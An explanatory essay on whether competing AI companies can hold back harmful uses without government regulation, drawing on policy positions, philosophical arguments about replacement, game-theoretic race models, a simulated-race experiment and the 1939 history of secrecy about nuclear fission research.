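# Whether Competing AI Companies Can Prevent Harmful Uses Without Government Regulation

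## The claim that competition defeats voluntary restraint

Companies that build artificial intelligence largely decide for themselves which uses of it to allow. A developer can refuse to build a system, refuse to sell it, or sell it on conditions. Doing so when no law requires it is voluntary restraint. This restraint matters because AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both beneficial and seriously harmful uses. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both people who repair the software and people who break into it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how each company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

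A common argument holds that voluntary restraint cannot work. Frontier developers, the companies building the most capable general-purpose models, compete for the same customers, investors and researchers, and a developer that holds back loses them to one that does not. In 2023, Time described a version of this worry, that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one may end up shaping the future.

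1. Someone will build and sell the technology, because it is valuable and more than one developer can make it.
2. One company's refusal therefore prevents nothing, since a rival will supply what the company would not (replacement).
3. Refusal is also costly. The company can expect to lose customers, investors, staff or its technical lead (competitive pressure).
4. So companies will not hold back, or not for long.
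5. So only an authority over all of them can prevent harmful uses.

People who argue that competition defeats voluntary restraint often make several claims at once, some of which can be true while others are false. Even if someone will eventually build a harmful product, a refusal that delays it by three years prevents three years of harm. A refusal that prevents nothing may still cost the company little, if the product was a small part of its business or if customers and staff like the company better for refusing. A company may also refuse at great cost because its founders or employees care about something besides market share.

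The conclusion is open to doubt even if companies never hold back alone. An article in Lawfare also treats AI risk as a collective action problem, but proposes self-regulatory organisations like finance's Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which an industry governs itself under federal supervision. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, similarly proposed an industry-backed standards body for frontier models, with federal oversight and voluntary audits. The heads of the largest laboratories already accept part of the case for government involvement. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role.

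If "someone will build it" means that nothing can stop the technology, then governments cannot stop it either, and the case for regulation fails along with the case for private restraint. The argument for regulation therefore requires a weaker premise, that someone will build it unless something binds every capable developer. This premise is more plausible, but it no longer makes the technology inevitable. The outcome depends on who the capable developers are and who has power over them.

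### Ways of holding back

How much work a rival has to do to replace a company depends on the form of restraint. If the company does not build a system, a rival has to do the research itself, which can take years if the work is hard, or hardly any time if others are already close. If the company builds the system but does not sell it, rivals know that such a system is possible, and an employee who leaves can take the know-how with them.

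Limiting uses is weaker still. The company sells the product but forbids some applications by contract, or adds filters that refuse certain requests, and a customer who wants a forbidden use only has to find another vendor. Delaying release is a temporary measure that helps if others can use the time, for instance if software makers can repair their flaws before attackers get a tool that finds them. Under joint limits, several companies accept the same restriction, which removes the closest substitutes and leaves only products from companies outside the agreement. How much that achieves depends on how good those products are.

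### Four positions

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, thinks binding rules that a public authority can enforce are necessary. In *Governing the AI Transition* (2026), he wrote that protecting the public interest takes rules because companies otherwise act unilaterally in their own interest. *The empty national AI policy framework* says, "Power does not regulate itself." Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. Wheeler complained in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that it left them free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. His reasoning does not really depend on competition, because it would also apply to a monopolist. He does grant that legislating in the middle of a technological transition is risky, since lawmakers tend to define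 the future by what they know today.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds that competition can either weaken or strengthen safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned of a race to the bottom, in which competitors cut safeguards one after another to avoid falling behind. He described Anthropic's strategy as an attempt to start a race to the top, in which companies compete on safety and copy one another's safeguards. In his view, staying out of the contest was never a solution, because it deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He thus uses the replacement claim as a reason to build AI.

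Yet in the same essay, a call to slow down, Amodei concedes much of Wheeler's argument. Anthropic voluntarily commits to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and then asks governments to require the same of its competitors. Amodei adds that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support. He cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them. Karpf argues that evaluators paid by the industry will come to serve its interests, and that evaluators earning a fifth of the staff's salary will soon apply to join the staff.

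David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, objects to slowing down at all. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he was among the technology figures who argued that a slowdown lets less scrupulous adversaries catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, he would regard their position as "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. The dare is a little unfair, because a company that believes in competitive pressure has an honest reason to want its rivals bound too. The point about adversaries is harder to answer, because it applies the replacement claim to countries, and no authority stands over all of them. A national regulator that holds its companies back can then lose ground to other countries, just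 as a single company can lose ground to its rivals. Amodei accepts a limited version of this argument, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states allows.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) disputes a premise that the other three mostly leave unchallenged, that technology follows a path the world must take. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argued that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces against them are "feebler than commonly thought". Her examples of valuable technologies that people slowed or did not pursue for safety or ethical reasons include human cloning, genetic modification of humans, nuclear energy and a great deal of medical research. US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease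 killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Technologies can also go undeveloped when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

AI Impacts has since looked for what it calls resisted technological temptations. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases in which an actor could expect to capture substantial value from a technology but gave it up over harms that would fall on others. Three finished studies, which AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises, cover the following:

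- Geoengineering to cool the planet, which might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and activist groups have effectively prevented the research.
- Nuclear power. Italy banned it outright, and in the United States safety oversight multiplied the cost of building a plant by ten.
- Trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Ethics boards stood in the way.

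These cases are evidence against the idea that profitable technologies are always developed without delay, but they are much weaker evidence that companies can restrain themselves. In nuclear power and vaccine trials, legislatures, regulators and review boards imposed the restraint, and AI Impacts found that norms were strongest when enforceable regulation backed them. Geoengineering is the best example of a norm working without a law, but it also shows how such a norm can weaken. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on the subject, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. According to AI Impacts, the biggest doubt about these cases is that it is unclear who could have captured the gains, so perhaps no single actor was ever strongly tempted. Investors in AI, by contrast, clearly expect to capture the gains, and a data centre training a dangerous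 model is harder to recognise than a reactor under construction.

### The excuse that someone else will do it

Philosophers have argued for half a century over whether "if I don't, someone else will" excuses anything. A standard case comes from Bernard Williams's half of Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism for and against*, and is described on the University of Notre Dame course page *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"*. George has just earned a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older chemist also has reservations about the research, but points out that the job will exist even if George refuses it. It would then go to someone with no scruples, who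 would push the research harder.

Utilitarianism judges an act only by its total consequences. Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"* quotes Williams as saying that, by this standard, George should accept the weapons research job because his family gains and the research goes more slowly. Williams thought this left out something essential, that George himself would be doing the work. In his view, a person loses his integrity if he treats his deepest objections as mere unpleasant feelings to be weighed against a salary.

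Two years later, Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, examined the same excuse as used by a weapons scientist and by defenders of British arms sales to South Africa. He called refusing to take part, whatever the consequences, the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's line about letting the lie come into the world but not through oneself. He objected that other people may suffer as a result of the refusal. He also thought that asking "what if everyone did that?" was not enough, because the act, fully described, is "taking the job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it", and if everyone did that, the outcome would be the same.

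Glover replied that the excuse usually rests on a mistake about the consequences. A scientist who turns down the weapons job may find useful work instead, while the person who replaces him might never have looked for any. His refusal also lowers the standing of such research among colleagues and leaves him free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover gave special weight to what he called spirals, in which the number of people acting in some way influences how many others do so. In a run on a currency, for example, each seller lowers confidence and prompts others to sell. But Glover admitted that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job, whereas a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could matter enormously.

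A leading AI company is much closer to Russell than to George. Its rivals, employees and customers watch what it does, so its refusal can start a spiral, such as a race to the top. Williams's point about integrity cannot show that a refusal prevents harm, but it can explain why engineers or founders refuse even when they expect no effect, which counts against the prediction that competition will always win.

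Glover also considered harms too small to notice. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal a different villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's plate. Each now claims to have harmed nobody perceptibly, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager. By the same reasoning, a company that is one of many suppliers of a harmful product is responsible for its share of the harm. This argument does not help when another supplier would fully replace the company, just as a villager would still lose the bean if another bandit were waiting to take it.

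### What a delay is worth

Even certain replacement is rarely instant or exact. Suppose a product does harm *h* for every month it is on sale, and a rival needs *T* months to offer its own version, which then does harm *h′* a month for *L* months. The original company's refusal changes the total by

harm avoided = *hT* + (*h* − *h′*)*L*.

If the two products are equally harmful, the second term is zero and the refusal prevents *hT*, the harm that would have occurred during the replacement time. If the rival's version has better safeguards, the refusal prevents more. But refusal can backfire if the replacement is more harmful, which is the worry about the reckless laboratory and George's zealous competitor. With *h* at 10 units a month and a delay of six months, refusal avoids 60 units of harm. A replacement that is a fifth more harmful adds 2 units a month, which cancels that benefit after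 30 months.

The formula holds the monthly harm constant, but the better argument for delay is that people can use the time to reduce it. Amodei thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they spent an extra year or two making models safer before those models reach critical levels of capability. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much. The value of a month of delay therefore depends on when it comes and how developers use it. Delay can also compound. AI Impacts found that restrictions on building nuclear plants slowed the learning that would have made later plants cheaper.

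Grace criticizes the habit of treating any delay that cannot last forever as worth "essentially zero time". Both the length of a delay and the quality of a replacement can be checked. For any case in which a developer held back, there are five things to find out.

1. Who held back, in which form, and what did it cost them?
2. Who else could supply the same thing at the time?
3. How long did the replacement take, if one came, and was it more or less harmful than the original would have been?
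4. Did the restraint prevent harm or only postpone it, and did anyone use the time?
5. What did governments do: require the restraint, stand behind it with a threat, ignore it, or push against it?

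## What models and experiments show about competing developers

A simple game can show when competition gives companies an incentive to abandon voluntary restraint. Two companies, A and B, each have an AI product that may be unsafe. Each can release it now or wait for tests that will show whether it is safe. An early release loses 4 on average, because the damages the company may have to pay outweigh the early profits. If both companies release early, they split the market and lose 2 each. The later market, once everyone knows which products are safe, is worth 20 on average. If both release early or both wait, they share it equally. If only one releases early, it gets 80%. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

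| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| **A releases early** | 12, 4 | 8, 8 |

Company A earns more by releasing early whatever company B does: 12 instead of 10 if B waits, and 8 instead of 4 if B releases early. B is in the same position, so both release early and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to wait does not help, because each company gains by breaking the promise.

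Now suppose the early company keeps only 65% of the later market, and everything else stays the same.

| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 7, 9 |
| **A releases early** | 9, 7 | 8, 8 |

If A expects B to wait, waiting earns A 10 and releasing earns it 9. If A expects B to release, waiting earns it 7 and releasing earns it 8. Each company does best by matching the other, so both waiting and both releasing are Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither company can gain by changing its choice alone. A believable promise to wait is enough here, since a company that trusts its rival to wait has no reason to cheat.

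The numbers are invented, but the games follow the formulas in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a study of when two competing companies release an AI product. The paper calls the second game a race driven by fear of missing out. The tables differ only in how much of the market a head start secures, so the same companies with the same risky product can be in either game.

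Similar products also make a race more likely. If two companies build on similar models, their products tend to be either both safe or both unsafe. A company whose product turns out to be safe will then probably face a safe rival, which is when a head start is worth most.

Both tables assume that tests catch every flaw. If tests miss some, a company can learn about its own product by watching what happens when a rival releases a similar one. Choi and colleagues found that companies may then wait for each other, and fewer release early than would maximise their combined profits. As the probability that the product is unsafe rises, the race to the bottom gives way to this free-riding. When the probability is high enough, no company releases early, with or without competition.

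So competition can also slow companies down. The public gains less from this than the companies do, because if one company does go first, its product is tested on customers and bystanders. The model also assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm. This assumption fails for open-weight AI models, because anyone can download and keep their trained parameters.

### The first models of an AI race

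*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that became a journal article in 2016, introduced the first model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can make up for weaker research by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

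Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), which gives

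probability of disaster = 1 − *μ*/(*en*),

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears.

Enmity measures how bad a team thinks a rival's success would be. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so a team loses nothing by risking a disaster to stop it. Amodei's fear of leaving AI to authoritarian powers is a case of high enmity. In this model, such fear makes developers take more risks, even if it is justified.

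More information usually makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn either their own capabilities or everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to skimp on safety, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. However, the teams choose their precautions only once and can't respond to a rival that cuts corners, so the model leaves out any restraint that depends on what the rival does.

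### When racing pays and when pacing pays

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) took up Amodei's call to slow down and asked when two profit-maximising companies would do so without government intervention. In their model, each company can change its speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more advanced company is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both companies' profits. Companies that pace stay exactly at the threshold and run no risk.

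A company's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's, where *α* is larger than *β*. Companies discount future profits at rate *r*. Suppose both companies start at the threshold, above which a disaster strikes at a constant hazard rate *λ*.

- If both pace, capabilities grow at speed *g* and profits at *g*(*α* − *β*), without risk. Each unit of starting profit is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).
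- If both race, profits grow faster, at *α* − *β*, but the hazard reduces the value of the future just as extra discounting would. Each unit is worth 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)).

Pacing and racing are worth the same when the hazard *λ* equals (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the extra profit growth from racing. Pacing is worth more when the hazard is higher. With *r* = 3, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoff is 0.5. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 and racing 0.345.

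As the first payoff table showed, two companies may race even when both would earn more by holding back. Fudenberg and Koh therefore worked out when racing or holding back is an equilibrium.

| Hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| From (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*)*α* | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1 | Only pacing |

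The same cutoffs apply if the hazard grows as companies move further above the threshold. In that case, *λ* is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the growing hazard.

The middle region exists because of *β*, the damage done by a rival's progress. When both companies slow down, each gives up some growth from its own capability but also suffers less from its rival's, so the net sacrifice is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing sacrifices the full (1 − *g*)*α*. Between these two values, companies hold back if they expect the same of each other, as in the second payoff table. The loss from a failed attempt can be small. In one of the paper's examples, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up and then has to race earns 0.3396 instead of 0.3448, or 1.5% less.

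Faster progress in safety, a higher hazard and more patient companies all favour pacing. Pacing also has to begin early enough. If the leader is already far above the threshold, it races forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and being exposed to disaster in the meantime.

These results contradict the claim that companies will never hold back, because companies slow down out of self-interest if a disaster is likely enough and would ruin them. But when the hazard is below the lower cutoff, both companies earn more by racing than by pacing, so they would not want an agreement to pace even if they could enforce it themselves.

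### Hidden capabilities

Companies often use their newest models internally before they release them, so rivals learn about new capabilities late. Fudenberg and Koh extended their model to include a fixed delay *L* between when a company develops a capability and when it deploys it. The rival sees the capability only at deployment. A company that breaks an understanding to pace can therefore race unnoticed for a time *L* and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Its rival can then start racing too, but the lead remains.

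Below the lower cutoff, companies do not pace whatever the delay, and above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay. Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. A delay of 1 is the time a racing company takes to add one unit of capability. With the example's values and a constant hazard, the formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. Companies therefore need to be able to monitor each other more closely when they have less reason of their own to fear a disaster.

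This appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in their model cannot respond to what they learn, whereas the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can punish cheating by racing. Information can therefore do good when it shows whether a rival is keeping its word, even though information about a rival's lead can do harm. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from outside evaluators who track their internal research. Amodei's offer to give evaluators employee-like access would provide this benefit, but only if rivals could see the results.

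### More rivals, and one company that slows down alone

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race that can include more than two companies. They compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work, and each divides its resources between speed and safety. In the model, if more companies share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

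When there are more than a certain number of companies, they race to reach AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained why in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Tan's *The Suicide Region* addresses the same puzzle for countries. Standard investment theory predicts that investors wait when uncertainty is extreme, yet the United States and China are both speeding up.

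Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk of catastrophe when there are few companies and raise it when there are many. Dziuda therefore suggested that governments might both limit the number of competitors and support those that remain. Limiting access to computing power, a common proposal, could raise that risk in a market with few companies.

In this model, when one company credibly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The replacement argument predicts the opposite. The model also supports the reply to Sacks that companies can sincerely want limits on their rivals as well as themselves.

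*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) quantifies the difference between restraint by one company and a rule for all of them. In its model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. A lab that gets through this period sooner has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the value of all three.

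| Scenario | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to the pace of the common rule | 69 months for that lab, about 20 for its rivals | 57% |
| Common rule with a delay of at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The inputs are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would reproduce that speed, so only the other rows are results. The common rule, which maximises the labs' combined payoff, cuts the share of computing power spent on capability research from 50% to 0.06%, which is close to a pause lasting several years.

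A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, while under the common rule 0.25 points is enough. Most of the difference arises because a lab that arrives earlier takes some of its rivals' chance of the prize. The rest arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own research adds.

When one lab slows down alone, its rivals reduce their research share from 50% to 35%. This still achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would bring. But Gan's formulas imply that the lab's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%, and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even after allowing for the lower risk of catastrophe. Each rival's payoff roughly doubles, so each lab would much prefer that another lab slow down.

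Rivals do not always slow down in response. According to Gan, they may speed up if the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' more hopeful result therefore depends on the market, and a company that plans to lead by example cannot assume that others will follow.

The results also change with the assumptions. If the racing labs face a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller drop in percentage points. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, labs never choose the assumed research share of 50%, however strong the contest is. Two racing labs would take 27.7 months, with a 53% probability of catastrophe, while four or five would take 14.6 months, with an 81% probability.

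Gan also considered what would happen if every lab published its findings at once. No lab could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, publication does not fully have this effect, because labs release findings late, keep some research private and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

### What Gan's model implies for the White House accord

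The White House accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. In Gan's model, it therefore does not slow the race, because a lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before. A voluntary pledge to limit speed would not last, because once the labs had slowed down, each would gain by speeding up again.

The accord could still reduce risk if it led companies to do more safety work. Gan tested this by raising the share of computing power that every lab used for safety research from 5% to 25%. The probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%. It would have fallen further if the labs had not raced harder, increasing their capability research from 50% to 75%. With safety research at 25% and a common rule on speed, the probability was 4%.

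A fall of 21 percentage points is slightly more than one lab achieves by slowing down alone, so the accord could still help in this model. But the accord does not require such an increase in safety research, and Gan did not model how well its audits would work. Turning the accord into law without limiting speed would leave the same weakness, so in this model what a rule covers matters as well as whether it is binding.

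### An experiment with a simulated race

Models show what companies would do if they calculated their best strategy, but people may behave differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people recruited online were paired as rival technology companies. The main analysis covers 338 participants. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, earning 2.4 units rather than 1 against a rival who chose Safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 against one who chose Unsafe. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players received 50 each.

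Unsafe choices created a risk of a setback that would make a winner lose everything. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, and 64% of the time in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

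The higher maximum may have made so little difference because a severe penalty for constantly choosing Unsafe does little to deter a player who can win by choosing it once. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins outright with only a 10% risk of a setback, even in the 90% group, for an expected payoff of about 99.

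After the predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had. Among players who had just played Safe in a fairly even race, the odds of playing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if their rival had played Unsafe. This resembles the second payoff table, in which each side does best by matching the other.

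The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This association was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. The pattern did not hold after a player's own Unsafe move.

These patterns come from exploratory analysis, and the researchers warn against reading them as cause and effect. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would behave without competition. The participants were members of the public competing for a bonus of a few pounds, with no staff, customers or reputation to consider. The finding about matching a rival is plausible and fits the theory, but it needs an experiment designed to test it.

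### Harm to people outside the companies

Most of these models concern a disaster that also ruins the companies, which gives the companies a reason to hold back. Misuse often gives them less reason to do so. If someone uses an AI model to defraud a pensioner or break into a hospital's computers, the victims bear most of the harm, and the company that sold the model may lose nothing.

In the example above from Fudenberg and Koh's model, a hazard of 0.9 allowed the companies to pace. Suppose that harmful events above the threshold are just as frequent, but only half of them end the companies' profits. The companies then take into account a hazard of only 0.45, which is below the lower cutoff of 0.5, so racing is the only outcome left even though the world is no safer. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies took any of society's losses into account.

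In the first payoff table, an early release lost money because the company expected to pay for damage. If the company paid for so little of the damage that an early release broke even, two companies that both released early would earn 10 each, the same as if both waited. If an early release made a profit, both would earn more by releasing early than by waiting. An agreement to wait would then cost them both money, so they would have no commercial reason to make one, even with better communication or monitoring between them.

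Making companies pay for more of the harm can change the outcome. If the expected loss from an early release rises from 4 to 7, the first table becomes a game of the second kind, in which each company waits if it expects the other to. Above 12, each company waits whatever its rival does. Choi and colleagues calculated the liability that would lead a single company to choose the best release date for society. If a disaster costs society *D*, and consumers gain *C* from a safe product for every 1 the company earns, the liability should be *D*/(1 + *C*). For a disaster that costs 100 and a product worth as much to consumers as to the company, the liability should be 50. This is less than the full damage because the company receives only part of the product's benefit.

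Competitors can still race even under the right liability rules, because liability does not remove the reward for going first. Choi and colleagues conclude that governments may need to regulate releases directly according to their risk, as the European Union's AI Act does.

A company can also lose customers or staff if it harms outsiders, which would discourage early release in the same way as liability. None of these models includes such losses, so they do not test Amodei's idea of a race to the top.

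## Nuclear technology: secret physics and controlled exports

In the models above, companies compete for profit. The physicists who realised in 1939 that a uranium bomb might be possible competed to publish first, because early publication brought them reputation and research funding. A few of them tried to persuade all the others to stop publishing, though no law required it. Decades later, firms that made industrial equipment had to decide whether to sell it to customers who might be building nuclear weapons.

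### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about nuclear chain reactions, in which particles released when one nucleus breaks up go on to break up others. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that in 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the versions he was considering then. Szilard predicted that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action".

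In January 1939 news reached New York that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron, an uncharged particle, strikes it. If each split, or fission, released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. "Nuts!" Fermi replied. He thought a chain reaction unlikely and believed a careful scientist should play down the possibility, while Szilard thought the careful approach was to assume it would happen.

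On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. In his recollections, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard said he had suggested that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission did release neutrons. But he had told Joliot to expect a cable if anyone agreed on definite steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He remarked that probably every nuclear physics laboratory was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

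The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. When the French publication reached New York, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which would determine whether a chain reaction could sustain itself. He also argued that continued silence would force Joliot to withhold his results too, since the Americans could read Joliot's results while he could not read theirs.

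Szilard and his friends then made a proper proposal, designed to reduce what physicists would lose by keeping their results secret. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so the submission date would prove who had been first. Editors would delay printing, and authors would share manuscripts with cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan could work but went along with it. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined, which mattered because nearly all important American physics papers passed through his office.

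Joliot's final answer, on 7 April, was to publish. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. His group also expected others to break the agreement, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia's physics department. If others published first, the French might not get the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought would come much sooner than a bomb. They also doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany. An American news service had already reported a related result from a laboratory in Washington. Szilard explained that this result was harmless and that the laboratory had promised to cooperate, but could not change Joliot's mind.

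Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, gives a simpler explanation, that Joliot refused "apparently" because of one letter that the *Physical Review* had received before all the Americans had joined. Weart's version is more convincing because it draws on what members of the French team later recalled. In both versions, a sign that someone else was already publishing helped persuade Joliot to publish too.

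Columbia gave up secrecy after only a few weeks and asked the journal to print its papers. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, more alarming than Columbia's estimate of about two. The French result convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research began in both countries. Soviet physicists may also have reacted to the result.

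The French published what another group withheld, partly because they expected someone else to publish it. This looks like a clear case of replacement, but the French overestimated the competition. They believed that scientists everywhere were working on the question, when only one other group, Columbia's, was doing a similar experiment. If both had stayed silent, the secret might have lasted for some time.

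### Breit's voluntary censorship

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. Scientists in the United States, which was still neutral, kept publishing. With Albert Einstein's help, Szilard had got the government to set up a committee on uranium, and he hoped it would deal with secrecy. He suggested paying young physicists extra if they gave up publications their careers depended on. In April 1940 an admiral attending the committee suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, but the government would not impose any itself.

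Szilard had already withheld his own paper, which concluded that a nuclear reactor could probably be made to work. He persuaded a graduate student to hold back a doctoral thesis already in proof, and a Princeton physicist to delay a paper predicting a new element that later proved usable in bombs. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed a step towards that element and had not seen how their finding related to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against its publication.

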